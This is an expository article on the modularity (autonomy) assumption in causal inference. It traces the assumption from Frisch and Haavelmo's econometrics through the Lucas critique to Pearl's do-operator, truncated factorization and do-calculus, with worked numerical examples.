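# The Modularity Assumption in Pearl's Causal Graphical Models

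## Causal graphs, interventions and the assumption of modularity

Causal graphical models represent cause and effect as variables joined by arrows. Researchers in epidemiology, economics, computer science and other fields use them to work out what would happen if someone intervened in a system, often from data collected by only observing it. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's version, this inference depends on modularity, the assumption that setting one variable from outside replaces whatever normally determines that variable and leaves whatever determines every other variable unchanged. Economists discussed a closely related idea, called autonomy, as early as the 1930s. The assumption is still disputed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general, and the statistician Philip Dawid regards modularity as a strong assumption that researchers must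 justify case by case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the usual first example, a barometer, to separate causes from mere correlates. Air pressure moves the needle and also affects the weather. A low reading is therefore a good predictor of storms, but pushing the needle down would not cause one.

### The barometer as a graph

The example has three variables: air pressure Z (low or high), the barometer needle X (low or high) and the weather Y (storm or no storm). A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, connects variables with arrows that never lead back to their starting point. Here one arrow runs from Z to X and another from Z to Y, and no arrow connects X and Y. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing into it, so pressure is the only parent of both the needle and the weather. An arrow stands for a direct cause, though "direct"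 is relative to the variables in the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. Adding a variable for the small metal capsule that shrinks and swells inside the barometer would replace the arrow from pressure to needle with two arrows, one from pressure to capsule and one from capsule to needle.

The graph also has a probabilistic side. The conditional probability P(x | z) is the probability that the needle reads x given that the pressure is z. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values, and for this graph it splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

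P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | z)

The factor for the weather leaves out the needle because, for anyone who already knows the pressure, the reading adds nothing.

Suppose, for example, that pressure is low on 30% of days. The needle reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. Storms come on 50% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others. The overall chance of a storm is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. The needle reads low on 34% of days, and a low reading coincides with a storm on 14.2% of days, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is 0.142 / 0.34, or about 0.42, nearly double the overall chance.

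Structural equations express the same system in another form:

Z = f(U₁), X = g(Z, U₂), Y = h(Z, U₃)

The U's are error terms, which stand for unobserved influences such as friction in the needle's pivot. The equations and the values of the error terms together determine every other variable, so all the randomness in the system comes from the error terms. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, call the equations, together with a probability distribution over the error terms, a structural causal model. A "mechanism" is whatever determines a variable from its parents, whether written as an equation or as a conditional distribution.

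### Seeing and doing

The figure of 0.42 describes seeing, where someone finds the needle low on a day when nobody has touched it. Pearl introduced a separate notation for doing, P(y | do(X = low)), which is the probability of a storm when someone sets the needle to low. The two quantities belong to different regimes, or circumstances in which data arise. A regime is observational if nobody sets anything from outside and interventional if somebody does.

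To represent the finger on the needle, one replaces the needle's equation with X = low and keeps the other two equations. The equation for the weather does not contain X, so the chance of a storm stays at 0.22. To do the same calculation with probabilities, one deletes the factor P(x | z) and keeps the rest, a rule called truncated factorization.

The data alone do not justify this answer. In a rival graph, the needle drives the pressure and the pressure drives the weather. Its factorization, P(x) × P(z | x) × P(y | z), assigns the same probability as before to every combination of needle, pressure and weather, so we could not distinguish the two graphs from any number of passive readings. But under the rival graph, pushing the needle to a low reading by hand would lower the pressure, and the chance of a storm would be 0.42.

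The right graph is not enough by itself either. All the numbers in the example come from undisturbed days, but the prediction is about a day when someone is holding the needle. Dawid (2024) writes in *What Is a Causal Graph?* that there is no logically necessary connection between the distributions in different regimes. The prediction therefore requires assuming modularity, which here means that pressure still has a 30% chance of being low, and low pressure still brings a storm half the time, while someone holds the needle.

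### Two formal versions

In one version of the assumption, each structural equation stays the same under interventions on other variables. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the main statistical frameworks, describe this as the key assumption linking the observational world to interventional ones. They call it autonomy and note that other writers call it invariance or modularity. In the barometer example, the function h, which turns pressure and error into weather, is the same whether or not someone sets the needle by hand.

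Dawid gives a compact statement of the other version, which concerns conditional distributions. The distribution of any variable in the graph given its parents is the same in a purely observational setting as in any setting where someone fixes some or all of the *other* variables, including its parents. In the barometer example, P(storm | low pressure) is 0.5 in every regime that does not intervene on the storm itself.

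Neither version implies that the rest of the system keeps its old values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the knob at 3 (high) and the other inputs at 1 (gas connected, igniter pressed, meat on the grill), the flame is 3 and the meat comes out at 3, well done. If someone then overrides the second equation and sets the flame to 1, the meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3 because it is upstream of the flame. The meat's value has changed, but the rule "Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on" has not, so a change in outcome after an intervention is not evidence against modularity. Modularity would fail if the cook produced the low flame by burning kerosene, and a kerosene flame at level 1 cooked meat as thoroughly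 as a gas flame at level 2, because this rule would no longer hold.

Wang and colleagues give more realistic cases in which modularity fails. Administering a treatment may change how patients behave or report their symptoms, and then the function that produces the outcome depends on whether patients chose the treatment or were assigned it.

Not every true equation is modular. Take two linear equations of a kind that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulability discusses: B = 2A + U and C = A + 3B + V. Substituting the first into the second gives C = 7A + W, where W stands for 3U + V. In undisturbed data, the new equation is exactly as correct as the one it replaces, so its fit to those data cannot show whether it would hold under an intervention. Suppose the original pair describes the real mechanisms, and someone raises B by one unit while leaving A alone. C then rises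 by three, so C = 7A + W is false with W at its old value.

### Three assumptions that are easy to confuse with modularity

The **causal Markov condition** holds when each variable is probabilistically independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes. In the barometer graph, it means that needle and weather are independent given the pressure. The condition concerns probabilities within a single regime, whereas modularity compares regimes, so Wang and colleagues list the two as separate clauses in their definition of a causal DAG.

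*Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (D'Amico, Pomponi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a student's hours of study affect an exam score, and the score affects the chance of a scholarship. Given the score, the hours carry no further information about the scholarship, as the Markov condition requires. The example can be extended to show how modularity differs. Suppose an official raises a student's score by hand. Modularity requires the scholarship committee to treat the altered score just as it would treat an earned one. If the committee hears of the change and discounts the new score, modularity fails, although the Markov condition still holds for every student whose score nobody changed.

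The Markov condition can also fail while modularity holds. If the barometer graph omits pressure and contains only the needle and the weather, with no arrow between them, the Markov condition fails because the two are correlated and the graph contains no cause to account for the correlation. Modularity still holds, because pushing the needle leaves the chance of a storm at 0.22.

Applied work does not always observe this distinction. D'Amico and colleagues estimate how wall insulation affects gas use in English homes, and their section headed "Modularity assumption" defines modularity as the causal Markov condition. They estimate that insulating the homes would reduce gas demand by about 19% on average. The Markov condition on its own cannot justify inferring the effect of this intervention from data on the surveyed homes. The inference also requires the invariance across regimes that other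 authors call modularity.

**Faithfulness** is the converse of the Markov condition. It holds when the graph implies every independence in the data. Suppose a drug directly lowers blood pressure by 6 points but also adds 2 kilograms of body weight, and each kilogram raises blood pressure by 3 points. The two effects cancel, so the drug and blood pressure look unrelated in the data. Faithfulness fails here, but modularity need not. If doctors could hold weight constant without disturbing anything else, the drug would lower blood pressure by 6 points, because the mechanism behind its direct effect would be unchanged. Researchers rely on faithfulness mainly when they try to infer an unknown graph from data. Exact cancellation requires very specific effect sizes, but Wang and colleagues caution that near-cancellation can be far more common and also causes trouble in finite samples.

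**Absence of confounding** means that no unmeasured common cause links the variables under study. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training programme. People with more education or stronger motivation (L) are more likely to enrol (A) and also more likely to find work (Y) whether they enrol or not. If researchers have recorded L, they can compute the effect of enrolment by averaging over it:

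P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(l) × P(y | a, l), summing over the values l

Researchers who have not recorded L cannot use this formula, even if the mechanism that turns training, education and motivation into employment is stable. Conversely, they might record every common cause and still get the programme's effect wrong if people an agency assigns to the programme respond to it differently from people who chose it.

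Confounding and modularity are therefore separate for structural equations, but less clearly so for conditional distributions. If we remove L from the graph and keep only the arrow from A to Y, motivation becomes part of the error term for Y. The equation for Y is the same in both regimes, but P(y | a) is not, because people who choose to enrol in the programme are more motivated on average than those whom an agency enrols at random. The equation version of modularity therefore holds for this graph, while the conditional-distribution version fails. Wang and colleagues state that the conditional-distribution version follows if the equations are autonomous *and* the error terms are independent of one another.

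The phrase "independent mechanisms", which is common in machine learning, also causes confusion because it has two meanings. Lange and Kording (2025) separate them in *Causality in the human niche*. The first is modularity itself, which means that intervening on one mechanism has no effect on the others. The second is the statistical claim that learning about one mechanism provides no information about another. They reject the statistical claim as a general guide, since a person who knows how a toggle switch works can make a good guess about an unfamiliar push button on the wall of a dark room, even if the two are modular.

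### What kind of assumption is it?

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about the status of modularity. One view is that modularity is part of what causation means. Pearl defines interventions in terms of distinct mechanisms, each of which can be disrupted without disrupting the rest, and Lange and Kording call modularity foundational to the study of causality. They note that it is required for the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observational data. On this view, if a model turns out not to be modular, the natural conclusion is that it has the wrong variables or the wrong arrows.

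Alternatively, modularity may be an empirical claim, true of some systems and false of others. Lange and Kording report Cartwright's objection that many real systems divide into intuitive and useful parts even though no physically possible intervention would alter one part alone. Such systems would have causes without being modular. Dawid insists that a graph embodies "many very strong properties" relating different regimes, and that researchers must ask whether each is justifiable in the application at hand, though he does not argue that modularity is usually false. If he is right, researchers need to know what could count as evidence, since data from a single regime cannot settle the question.

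Modularity may instead be a modelling convention. Bareinboim and colleagues introduce mechanisms as "assumed to be invariant unless explicitly intervened on". An intervention is then an operation on a set of equations, and the other equations stay fixed because the modeller has stipulated that they do. No observation could refute that stipulation, but it would remain an open question whether anything a doctor, a government or an experimenter can do corresponds to the operation in the model.

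## Autonomous equations in economics, 1938 to 1976

Governments in the 1930s wanted to know what a new tax or interest rate would do, but economists only had data from years under the old policies. In July 1938 a conference met in Cambridge, England, to discuss the statistical models of the business cycle that the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had built for the League of Nations. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum for the conference on the difference between statistical and theoretical relations. He called some relations "autonomous", meaning that they stay the same when someone changes their inputs from outside (Heckman and Pinto, 2013, *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*).

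### The car and its throttle

Trygve Haavelmo, who had worked under Frisch in Oslo, developed the idea in a 1944 monograph, *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*. Haavelmo imagines a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests yield an accurate formula relating the position of the gas pedal to the car's top speed, and a driver could rely on it. But the formula does not explain how the car works, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes, so it has very little autonomy. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have a great deal of autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

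Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Haavelmo considers all the structures an economy might conceivably have and picks out those in which a given relation holds. The larger this group, the more autonomous the relation. Haavelmo calls a relation "confluent" if it is derived by combining several others. A confluent relation can never be more autonomous than the relations it combines, since it depends on all of them. The equation C = 7A + W in the previous section was confluent.

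A longer example in the monograph concerns banks, and here the confluent relation gets even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose that two relations hold whatever the banks do:

- New lending in excess of savings = −m × (bank rate − normal rate)
- Rise in prices = k × new lending in excess of savings

The normal rate is the interest rate at which firms borrow exactly what households save, and m and k are positive. If the banks hold their rate above normal, prices fall. Now suppose that for some years the banks protect themselves by raising their rate whenever lending runs ahead of savings:

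- Rise in bank rate = c × new lending in excess of savings

Together, this rule and the price equation imply that prices rise by k/c times the rise in bank rate. In the data from those years, prices and interest rates go up together. This relation holds only while the banks follow their rule, so a government would be wrong to infer from it that raising interest rates would push prices up.

Haavelmo also states the general case. If we replace one equation in a system with a different function and leave the others unchanged, the others still hold "by definition". But if we had already solved the system, so that each variable depends only on quantities given from outside, some or all of the solved equations may now be wrong. This is close to what Pearl would later call modularity. Haavelmo cautions that no one can tell whether an equation is autonomous by looking at it, because an equation of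 the same form may be autonomous in one model and not in another. The fact that a relation has held in the past is also weak evidence, since it may have persisted only because nothing disturbed it. Finding autonomous relations takes factual knowledge and intuition, and Haavelmo calls it an art.

### Setting one variable in a two-equation system

Haavelmo's paper of 1943, *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations*, had already shown why a regression may not answer a policy question. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, reduces the argument to two equations in which each variable depends on the other. With numbers added for illustration, let x be national income and y consumption, both measured as deviations from their usual levels:

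y = 0.5x + e₁

x = 0.5y + e₂

Households spend half of any extra income, and half of any extra spending returns to them as income. The error terms e₁ and e₂ are independent, average zero and have equal variances. (The arrows here would form a loop, so this system is not a DAG.) Solving the two equations together gives:

x = (0.5e₁ + e₂) / 0.75

y = (e₁ + 0.5e₂) / 0.75

The slope of a regression of y on x is their covariance divided by the variance of x. The factor 0.75 cancels, which leaves (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8. In years when income happens to be one unit above its usual level, consumption is therefore on average 0.8 units above its usual level. Only 0.5 of this is the effect of income on consumption. The other 0.3 arises because when households spend more for reasons other than income (a high e₁), their spending also raises income, so high-income years tend to be years with a high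 e₁.

Suppose the government now uses taxes and public spending to hold income at x = 1. The second equation no longer determines income, and the first becomes y = 0.5 + e₁, so consumption rises by 0.5 on average. A planner who trusted the regression would have expected a rise of 0.8.

This answer assumes that the first equation still holds under the policy. If households regard the government's support as temporary and spend only a fifth of it, consumption rises by 0.2. The data from before the policy are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which answer is right. In Haavelmo's own version, the government adjusts its spending to keep income constant, and the equations for consumption and private investment stay the same. He thought this was natural because the government was then "performing 'experiments' of the type we had in mind" when writing each equation.

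Researchers took a long time to understand this point. Pearl describes a 1992 exchange between the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth over the term ax in an equation like the first one above. Goldberger read it as the expected value of y "if x were fixed". Wermuth objected that ax could not mean this, because it differs from the expected value of y among cases where x has that value. Each quoted Haavelmo against the other.

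### From causal ordering to wiping out an equation

An equals sign has no direction, so a system of equations does not wear its causal order on its face. In 1953 the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a way to find one. Look for the smallest set of equations that can be solved without the rest, solve it, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. Variables solved at an earlier stage come causally before the later ones that depend on them. Take a small system for weather, wheat harvest and wheat price:

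- Weather = 5
- Harvest = 2 × Weather
- Price = 30 − Harvest

Only the first equation can be solved alone. It fixes the weather, which then fixes the harvest at 10, which fixes the price at 20. But the equations Harvest = 10, Weather = Harvest / 2 and Price = 30 − Harvest have the same solution, and applying the procedure to them puts the harvest before the weather. The ordering therefore means something only if each equation stands for a separate mechanism. Simon accordingly tied the ordering to interventions, saying that it has practical content to the extent that one can match each possible alteration of the system to particular equations. *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables* (2013) traces the two attributes that separate structural equations from ordinary algebra, autonomy and asymmetry, to Haavelmo and Simon. Asymmetry means that the right-hand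 side of an equation determines the left and not the reverse, as in an assignment in a computer program.

In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) discussed systems in which causation seems to run in a circle, like the one for income and consumption. They interpreted such a system as an approximation to an underlying causal chain, or as a description of the state the chain settles into. For instance, this month's consumption might depend on last month's income, and this month's income on this month's consumption. If the error terms stay constant, the monthly values converge on the solution of the two equations above.

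Pearl credits Wold and Strotz with the step from Haavelmo's adjustable government spending to "wiping out" an equation. Haavelmo would keep the income equation and add a term for government spending, x = 0.5y + e₂ + g, with g chosen to hold x at 1. In a year when both error terms are zero, this requires g = 0.75. Wold and Strotz would delete the equation and write x = 1. Consumption is the same either way. Haavelmo's version also shows how much the government must spend, which a finance ministry would need to know, whereas Wold and Strotz's can be used without specifying how anyone brings the change about. Pearl later turned deletion into the do-operator.

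### Lucas and the equations that shift

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American macroeconomist Robert Lucas argued that the equations in the large forecasting models of the day were not autonomous. Economists usually estimated a model's equations from past data, fed in a new policy and read off the results. Lucas pointed out that these results mean nothing unless the equations stay the same when the policy changes. But the equations describe the decisions of households and firms, and those decisions depend on expectations, which depend in turn on the policy.

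One of Lucas's examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Sellers can see the price in their own market but cannot tell at once whether a rise reflects stronger demand for their product or general inflation. If prices rise faster than they expected, they put part of the surprise down to stronger demand and produce more. In simplified notation:

Output = normal output + b × (inflation − expected inflation)

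Suppose that b is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so that people expect 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. An economist who has no data on expectations fits the line

Output = normal output − 1% + 0.5 × inflation

The fit is good, and adding inflation from earlier years would not improve it. To raise output, a government then decides to keep inflation at 6% permanently. The fitted line predicts output 2% above normal, but once people expect 6% inflation, the intercept falls from −1% to −3% and output returns to normal.

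The slope, b, can also change. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to the share of unexpected price variation that comes from differences between markets rather than from general inflation. If a new policy makes inflation more erratic, this share falls and sellers respond less to any given surprise. For example, if the two sources start with equal variance and the variance of general inflation then triples, the share falls from a half to a quarter, and b halves.

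Under modularity, the fitted line is a mechanism that should stay the same after an intervention on inflation, but a lasting change in policy alters it. A single surprise would not, because it leaves expectations unchanged. Haavelmo had discussed a similar possibility in 1944, describing consumers who "see things differently" once a price change has actually put them in a new position, so that their old demand curve no longer applies. Lucas acknowledged that earlier econometricians, including Tinbergen, had anticipated most of the criticism.

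The shifts can be large. Lucas reworked a well-known study of how tax credits affect business investment, which had treated every credit as permanent. If firms know that a credit will usually last one year and then disappear for about five, they rush to invest while it is available. On these assumptions, switching the credit on has about 4.5 times the effect of a permanent credit. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce this figure somewhat. The figure is calculated from a model rather than measured from what firms did, and Lucas's argument alone is not enough to determine how far any particular equation has shifted. Keynesian economists tried to measure the effects of changes in policy regime and generally looked for other causes of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s.

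Lucas still thought that some relationships are stable. Sellers' willingness to shift production from one period to another, for example, should depend on tastes and technology and change little with policy. The remedy is to model expectations explicitly and let them respond to policy. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* uses a method of this kind to simulate different rates of money growth in two existing models of the American economy.

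Pearl accepts the example but argues that the model was asked the wrong question. If a policy changes both inflation and expectations, analysts should ask for the effect of the policy with all its side effects, not the effect of setting inflation alone. This preserves modularity for the larger model, but it requires knowing about the side effects beforehand, and in Lucas's example the data from the 2% years contain no sign of them.

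### Two modern readings of Haavelmo

Pearl claims Haavelmo as a forerunner, as do Heckman and Pinto, but they represent the change to a single equation differently from Pearl. Pearl takes Haavelmo's central discovery to be the procedure of modifying the equation that determines a variable, keeping all the others intact, and solving the new system. On this reading, the coefficient 0.5 in the consumption equation is the change in average consumption per unit of income when someone sets income from outside.

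Heckman and Pinto leave the income equation in place and replace income in the consumption equation with a hypothetical variable that is independent of the error terms. In the example, consumption becomes y = 0.5x̃ + e₁, where x̃ is the hypothetical income, while actual income still follows x = 0.5y + e₂. When x̃ is 1, consumption averages 0.5 and actual income averages 0.25, but actual income no longer influences consumption. This approach is attractive because "setting income to 1" becomes ordinary conditioning on x̃ = 1 in the hypothetical model, which standard probability theory covers.

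For DAGs, the two methods agree whenever the hypothetical variable replaces the original in every equation that takes the original as an input. Heckman and Pinto prove this, and Pearl considers the difference one of presentation. Heckman and Pinto see an advantage in being able to replace the variable in only some equations. For example, the drug from the previous section lowers blood pressure directly but raises it through weight gain. Using a hypothetical dose in the weight equation alone would isolate the effect that runs through weight.

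Both methods assume autonomy. Heckman and Pinto's hypothetical income gives the right answer only if households would respond to it as they responded to income in the old data, and Pearl's modified system requires the same assumption.

Heckman and Pinto disagree more sharply with Pearl about loops. They argue that DAGs cannot represent simultaneous equations without violating autonomy and that Haavelmo's approach covers them naturally. Pearl replies that the same procedure works for systems with loops, although some computations become harder. Heckman and Pinto concede that their own method can vary hypothetical income or hypothetical consumption separately, but in general cannot vary both at once, independently of everything else, and still satisfy the two original equations.

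## How Pearl's do-operator uses modularity, 1986 to 2000

To wipe out an equation, economists first needed to have one, and they usually assumed it was linear. Doctors rarely know the equation for how a drug and an illness determine recovery, and may have only the recovery rates of different groups of patients. Between 1986 and 1995, researchers in epidemiology, philosophy and computer science worked out how to predict the effects of interventions from such rates.

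### One formula under three names

The epidemiologist James Robins published the first version in 1986, in a paper on mortality among workers who face a hazard for a long time. Workers who fall ill tend to leave hazardous jobs, so those who stay longest are often the healthiest, and the hazard looks safer than it is. Suppose, for example, that 40% of workers are ill after a year in such a job. All the healthy workers stay for a second year, but only a quarter of the ill ones do. Of those who stay, 30% of the ill and 10% of the healthy die within ten years, which makes about 13% of the two-year workers. To predict what would happen if everyone had to stay, one averages over the workers' health at the end of the first year:

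P(death | do(stay)) = Σ P(health) × P(death | health, stay), summing over ill and healthy

This gives 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%. The formula omits the probability that a worker in a given state of health stays, because workers no longer choose whether to stay. It assumes that ill workers whom the employer keeps in the job die at the same rate as ill workers who chose to stay. For longer exposures, the calculation predicts health one year at a time from the history so far. Robins called the formula the g-computation algorithm formula, now usually shortened to the g-formula.

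In 1993 the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines stated the result for DAGs and called it the manipulation theorem. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, credits them with the first graphical account of manipulation and reports their remark that Fienberg had independently conjectured the formula in a 1991 seminar. Pearl's 1993 paper represented interventions as extra variables in the graph, whereas the 1995 paper starts from structural equations and Strotz and Wold's idea of wiping out an equation. Wang and colleagues treat the g-formula, the manipulation theorem and Pearl's truncated factorization as a single result, which Robins found first and the others rediscovered.

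The 1995 paper also defines the simplest kind of intervention, which Pearl calls atomic. It frees a variable from its old mechanism and puts it under a new one that sets its value "while keeping all other mechanisms unperturbed". Modularity is therefore part of the definition. A doctor who puts patients on a drug and changes their diet in the process has not performed an atomic intervention on the drug. Pearl's later book instead makes modularity a condition on the graph.

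### The definition of a causal Bayesian network

The first chapter of *Causality* (2000, second edition 2009), *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, contains the book's definition. The chapter's example is a pavement beside a lawn. The season affects the rain and whether a sprinkler is on, the rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether the pavement is slippery.

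Pearl starts from a collection of probability distributions, one for the undisturbed system and one for every way of setting some of its variables. Five variables with two values each would already give 3⁵ = 243 distributions, because someone can leave each variable alone or set it to either value. A DAG is a causal Bayesian network for the collection if every distribution in it meets three conditions. Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl, in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, give them convenient names:

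- Markov: the causal Markov condition holds within the distribution. While someone holds the sprinkler on, for instance, the season must carry no further information about slipperiness for anyone who knows whether the pavement is wet.
- Effectiveness: a variable that someone sets has the chosen value with probability 1. This fails if a timer keeps switching the sprinkler off again.
- Modularity: every variable that nobody sets keeps its undisturbed distribution given its parents. (If someone holds the sprinkler on, the condition applies only to cases with the sprinkler on.)

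In the light-switch example in *Probabilistic Causal Models*, P(light on | switch up) can meet this last condition, but P(switch up | light off) cannot. This is because finding the light off is evidence about the switch's position, while unscrewing the bulb is not.

### Deriving the truncated factorization

Suppose someone turns the sprinkler on and holds it on. Let P stand for probabilities in the undisturbed system and P* for probabilities during the intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give a three-step derivation for the general case.

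By the Markov condition, P* splits into one factor per variable:

P*(season) × P*(rain | season) × P*(on | season) × P*(wet | rain, on) × P*(slippery | wet)

By effectiveness, P*(on | season) equals 1 and drops out:

P*(season) × P*(rain | season) × P*(wet | rain, on) × P*(slippery | wet)

By modularity, each remaining factor has the same value as in the undisturbed system:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(wet | rain, on) × P(slippery | wet)

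In general, for any set of variables X and any combination of values v that agrees with X = x,

P(v | do(X = x)) = Π P(vᵢ | parents of Vᵢ), multiplying over the variables outside X

and every combination that disagrees with X = x has probability zero. Until the last step, all the probabilities belong to a regime from which researchers may have no data at all. Only modularity connects them to the data from the undisturbed system. The last step also uses it four times, once for each factor, and it could fail for one factor alone. If the person turning on the sprinkler also turned up the water pressure, P(wet | rain, on) would change and the other three factors would not.

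Conversely, if truncated factorization gives the right distribution for every intervention, then all three conditions hold. To prove modularity from the formula, Bareinboim and colleagues write P*(vᵢ | parents) as a ratio of two sums of products. The factors for variables later in the order than Vᵢ sum to one, and the remaining sums in the numerator and denominator cancel, leaving only P(vᵢ | parents). Wang and colleagues instead define modularity as the truncated factorization itself.

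Researchers could test each instance of the condition by setting some variables and checking whether another still responds to its parents as before. But there are far too many instances to test. In a graph of 20 variables, researchers could set any of 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 nonempty sets of other variables for each variable they check. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore offer an equivalent definition whose main condition concerns pairs of variables. If no arrow runs from one variable to another, changing the first while holding the rest constant must leave the second unchanged.

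### A worked example

The following numbers are for a hospital where patients choose whether to have a treatment. Z is severity (1 for severe, 0 for mild), X is treatment and Y is recovery. Severity affects both treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery.

| | Severe (Z = 1) | Mild (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of treatment | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recovery with treatment | 0.5 | 0.9 |
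| Recovery without treatment | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Treatment goes with a 20-point higher recovery rate in both groups. But 80% of the patients who have the treatment are severe cases, against 20% of those who do not. The observed recovery rates are therefore:

- with treatment: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58
- without treatment: 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62

Judged by these two figures alone, the treatment looks slightly harmful. To predict recovery if the hospital treated everyone, or no one, one deletes the factor P(x | z) and keeps the other two, P(z) and P(y | x, z). Half of the patients are then severe in either case:

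- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70
- P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50

The graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so the Markov condition places no restriction on their joint distribution. The step from the table to 0.70 depends only on modularity and on the hospital managing to treat everyone.

The same operation works on a structural causal model. Let U₁, U₂ and U₃ be independent error terms, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

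- Z = 1 if U₁ is below 0.5
- X = 1 if U₂ is below 0.8 (severe cases) or 0.2 (mild cases)
- Y = 1 if U₃ is below the recovery rate in the table for that X and Z

These equations reproduce the table exactly. To model treating everyone, we replace the second equation with X = 1 and leave the others unchanged. Severe patients then recover if U₃ is below 0.5 and mild patients if it is below 0.9, which again gives a recovery probability of 0.70. Wang and colleagues explain that one can always build such equations for a causal DAG, usually in more than one way.

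### When imposed treatment does nothing

Now suppose the treatment is a course of exercises. Patients who choose it do the exercises properly, but patients who are ordered to take it do them carelessly and get no benefit, even if they would otherwise have chosen it. If the hospital makes everyone take the course, severe patients recover at a rate of 0.3 and mild patients at 0.7, as they would without treatment. The true value of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, but the formula still gives 0.70.

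No amount of observational data could reveal the mistake. As long as patients choose their own treatment, every combination of severity, treatment and recovery is exactly as common as in the hospital where orders make no difference. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, calls the causal assumptions behind such inferences unfalsifiable. That is right if researchers have only observational data, but an experiment could refute the assumption made here.

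If the hospital did impose the treatment and only 30% of severe patients recovered, instead of the predicted 50%, an unmeasured common cause could not be the whole explanation, even if fitter patients were more likely both to choose the exercises and to recover. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 are severe, 400 of those choose treatment and 200 of the 400 recover. If the mechanism for recovery were the same when the hospital imposed treatment, those 200 would still recover, since their treatment would not change. But only 150 severe patients recover when the hospital treats all 500.

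Bareinboim and colleagues state the general rule behind this argument, P(y | do(x)) ≥ P(x, y), and credit it to Tian and others. The rule can miss violations. If the hospital had not recorded severity, it would see 500 recoveries under the policy, compared with 290 patients who had both chosen treatment and recovered, so the inequality would hold despite the violation. Tian and Pearl had earlier described every set of distributions that local interventions on a causal Bayesian network can produce, and derived tests for networks with unmeasured variables.

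### Back-door adjustment

Researchers often cannot measure all the parents of a treatment. Pearl's back-door criterion shows which other variables they can adjust for instead. It depends on whether paths are blocked, where a path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, regardless of the arrows' directions. Knowing a variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it, as knowing the season blocks the path from sprinkler to rain. But if two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is blocked until that variable or one of its effects is known. For example, rain and the sprinkler both wet the pavement, so someone who finds the pavement wet and the sprinkler off should suspect rain.

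A set of variables Z satisfies the criterion if it contains no effects of the treatment X and blocks every path to the outcome Y that begins with an arrow into X. One can then average over Z, as over education and motivation in the job-training example:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summing over the values z

Suppose doctors in another hospital choose treatments by a test score, which reflects severity but does not itself affect recovery. Adjusting for the score is then enough to estimate the treatment's effect on recovery, even if nobody has recorded severity.

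Probability theory alone gives P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P(z | do(x)), and two substitutions turn this into the back-door formula. The first replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z), which assumes that imposing the treatment does not change whatever determines the test score. The second replaces P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z), which assumes that patients with a given score respond to an imposed treatment as they would to a chosen one. With the exercise course, P(z) is still correct, but P(y | x, z) is 0.5 for severe patients when it should be 0.3. Wang and colleagues note that Pearl's proof of the back-door criterion uses only the g-formula, so it does not require structural equations.

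### The three rules of do-calculus

In his 1995 paper, Pearl generalises these substitutions into the do-calculus. In the rules below, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables, and "blocked" means that X and W together block every path between Y and Z.

1. Dropping an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if Y and Z are blocked in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. Replacing doing with seeing: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if they are blocked in the graph without the arrows into X or out of Z.
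3. Dropping an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if they are blocked in the graph without the arrows into X or into Z. (If W contains effects of some members of Z once the arrows into X are gone, the arrows into those members stay.)

Pearl derives all three rules from the idea that an intervention replaces one mechanism and leaves the rest unchanged. Rule 1 requires the least because both sides of its equation describe the same regime, so the reduced graph only has to give the right independences while X is held fixed. Rules 2 and 3 compare different regimes and can fail even when every independence in the graph is correct. Rule 2 fails for the exercise course.

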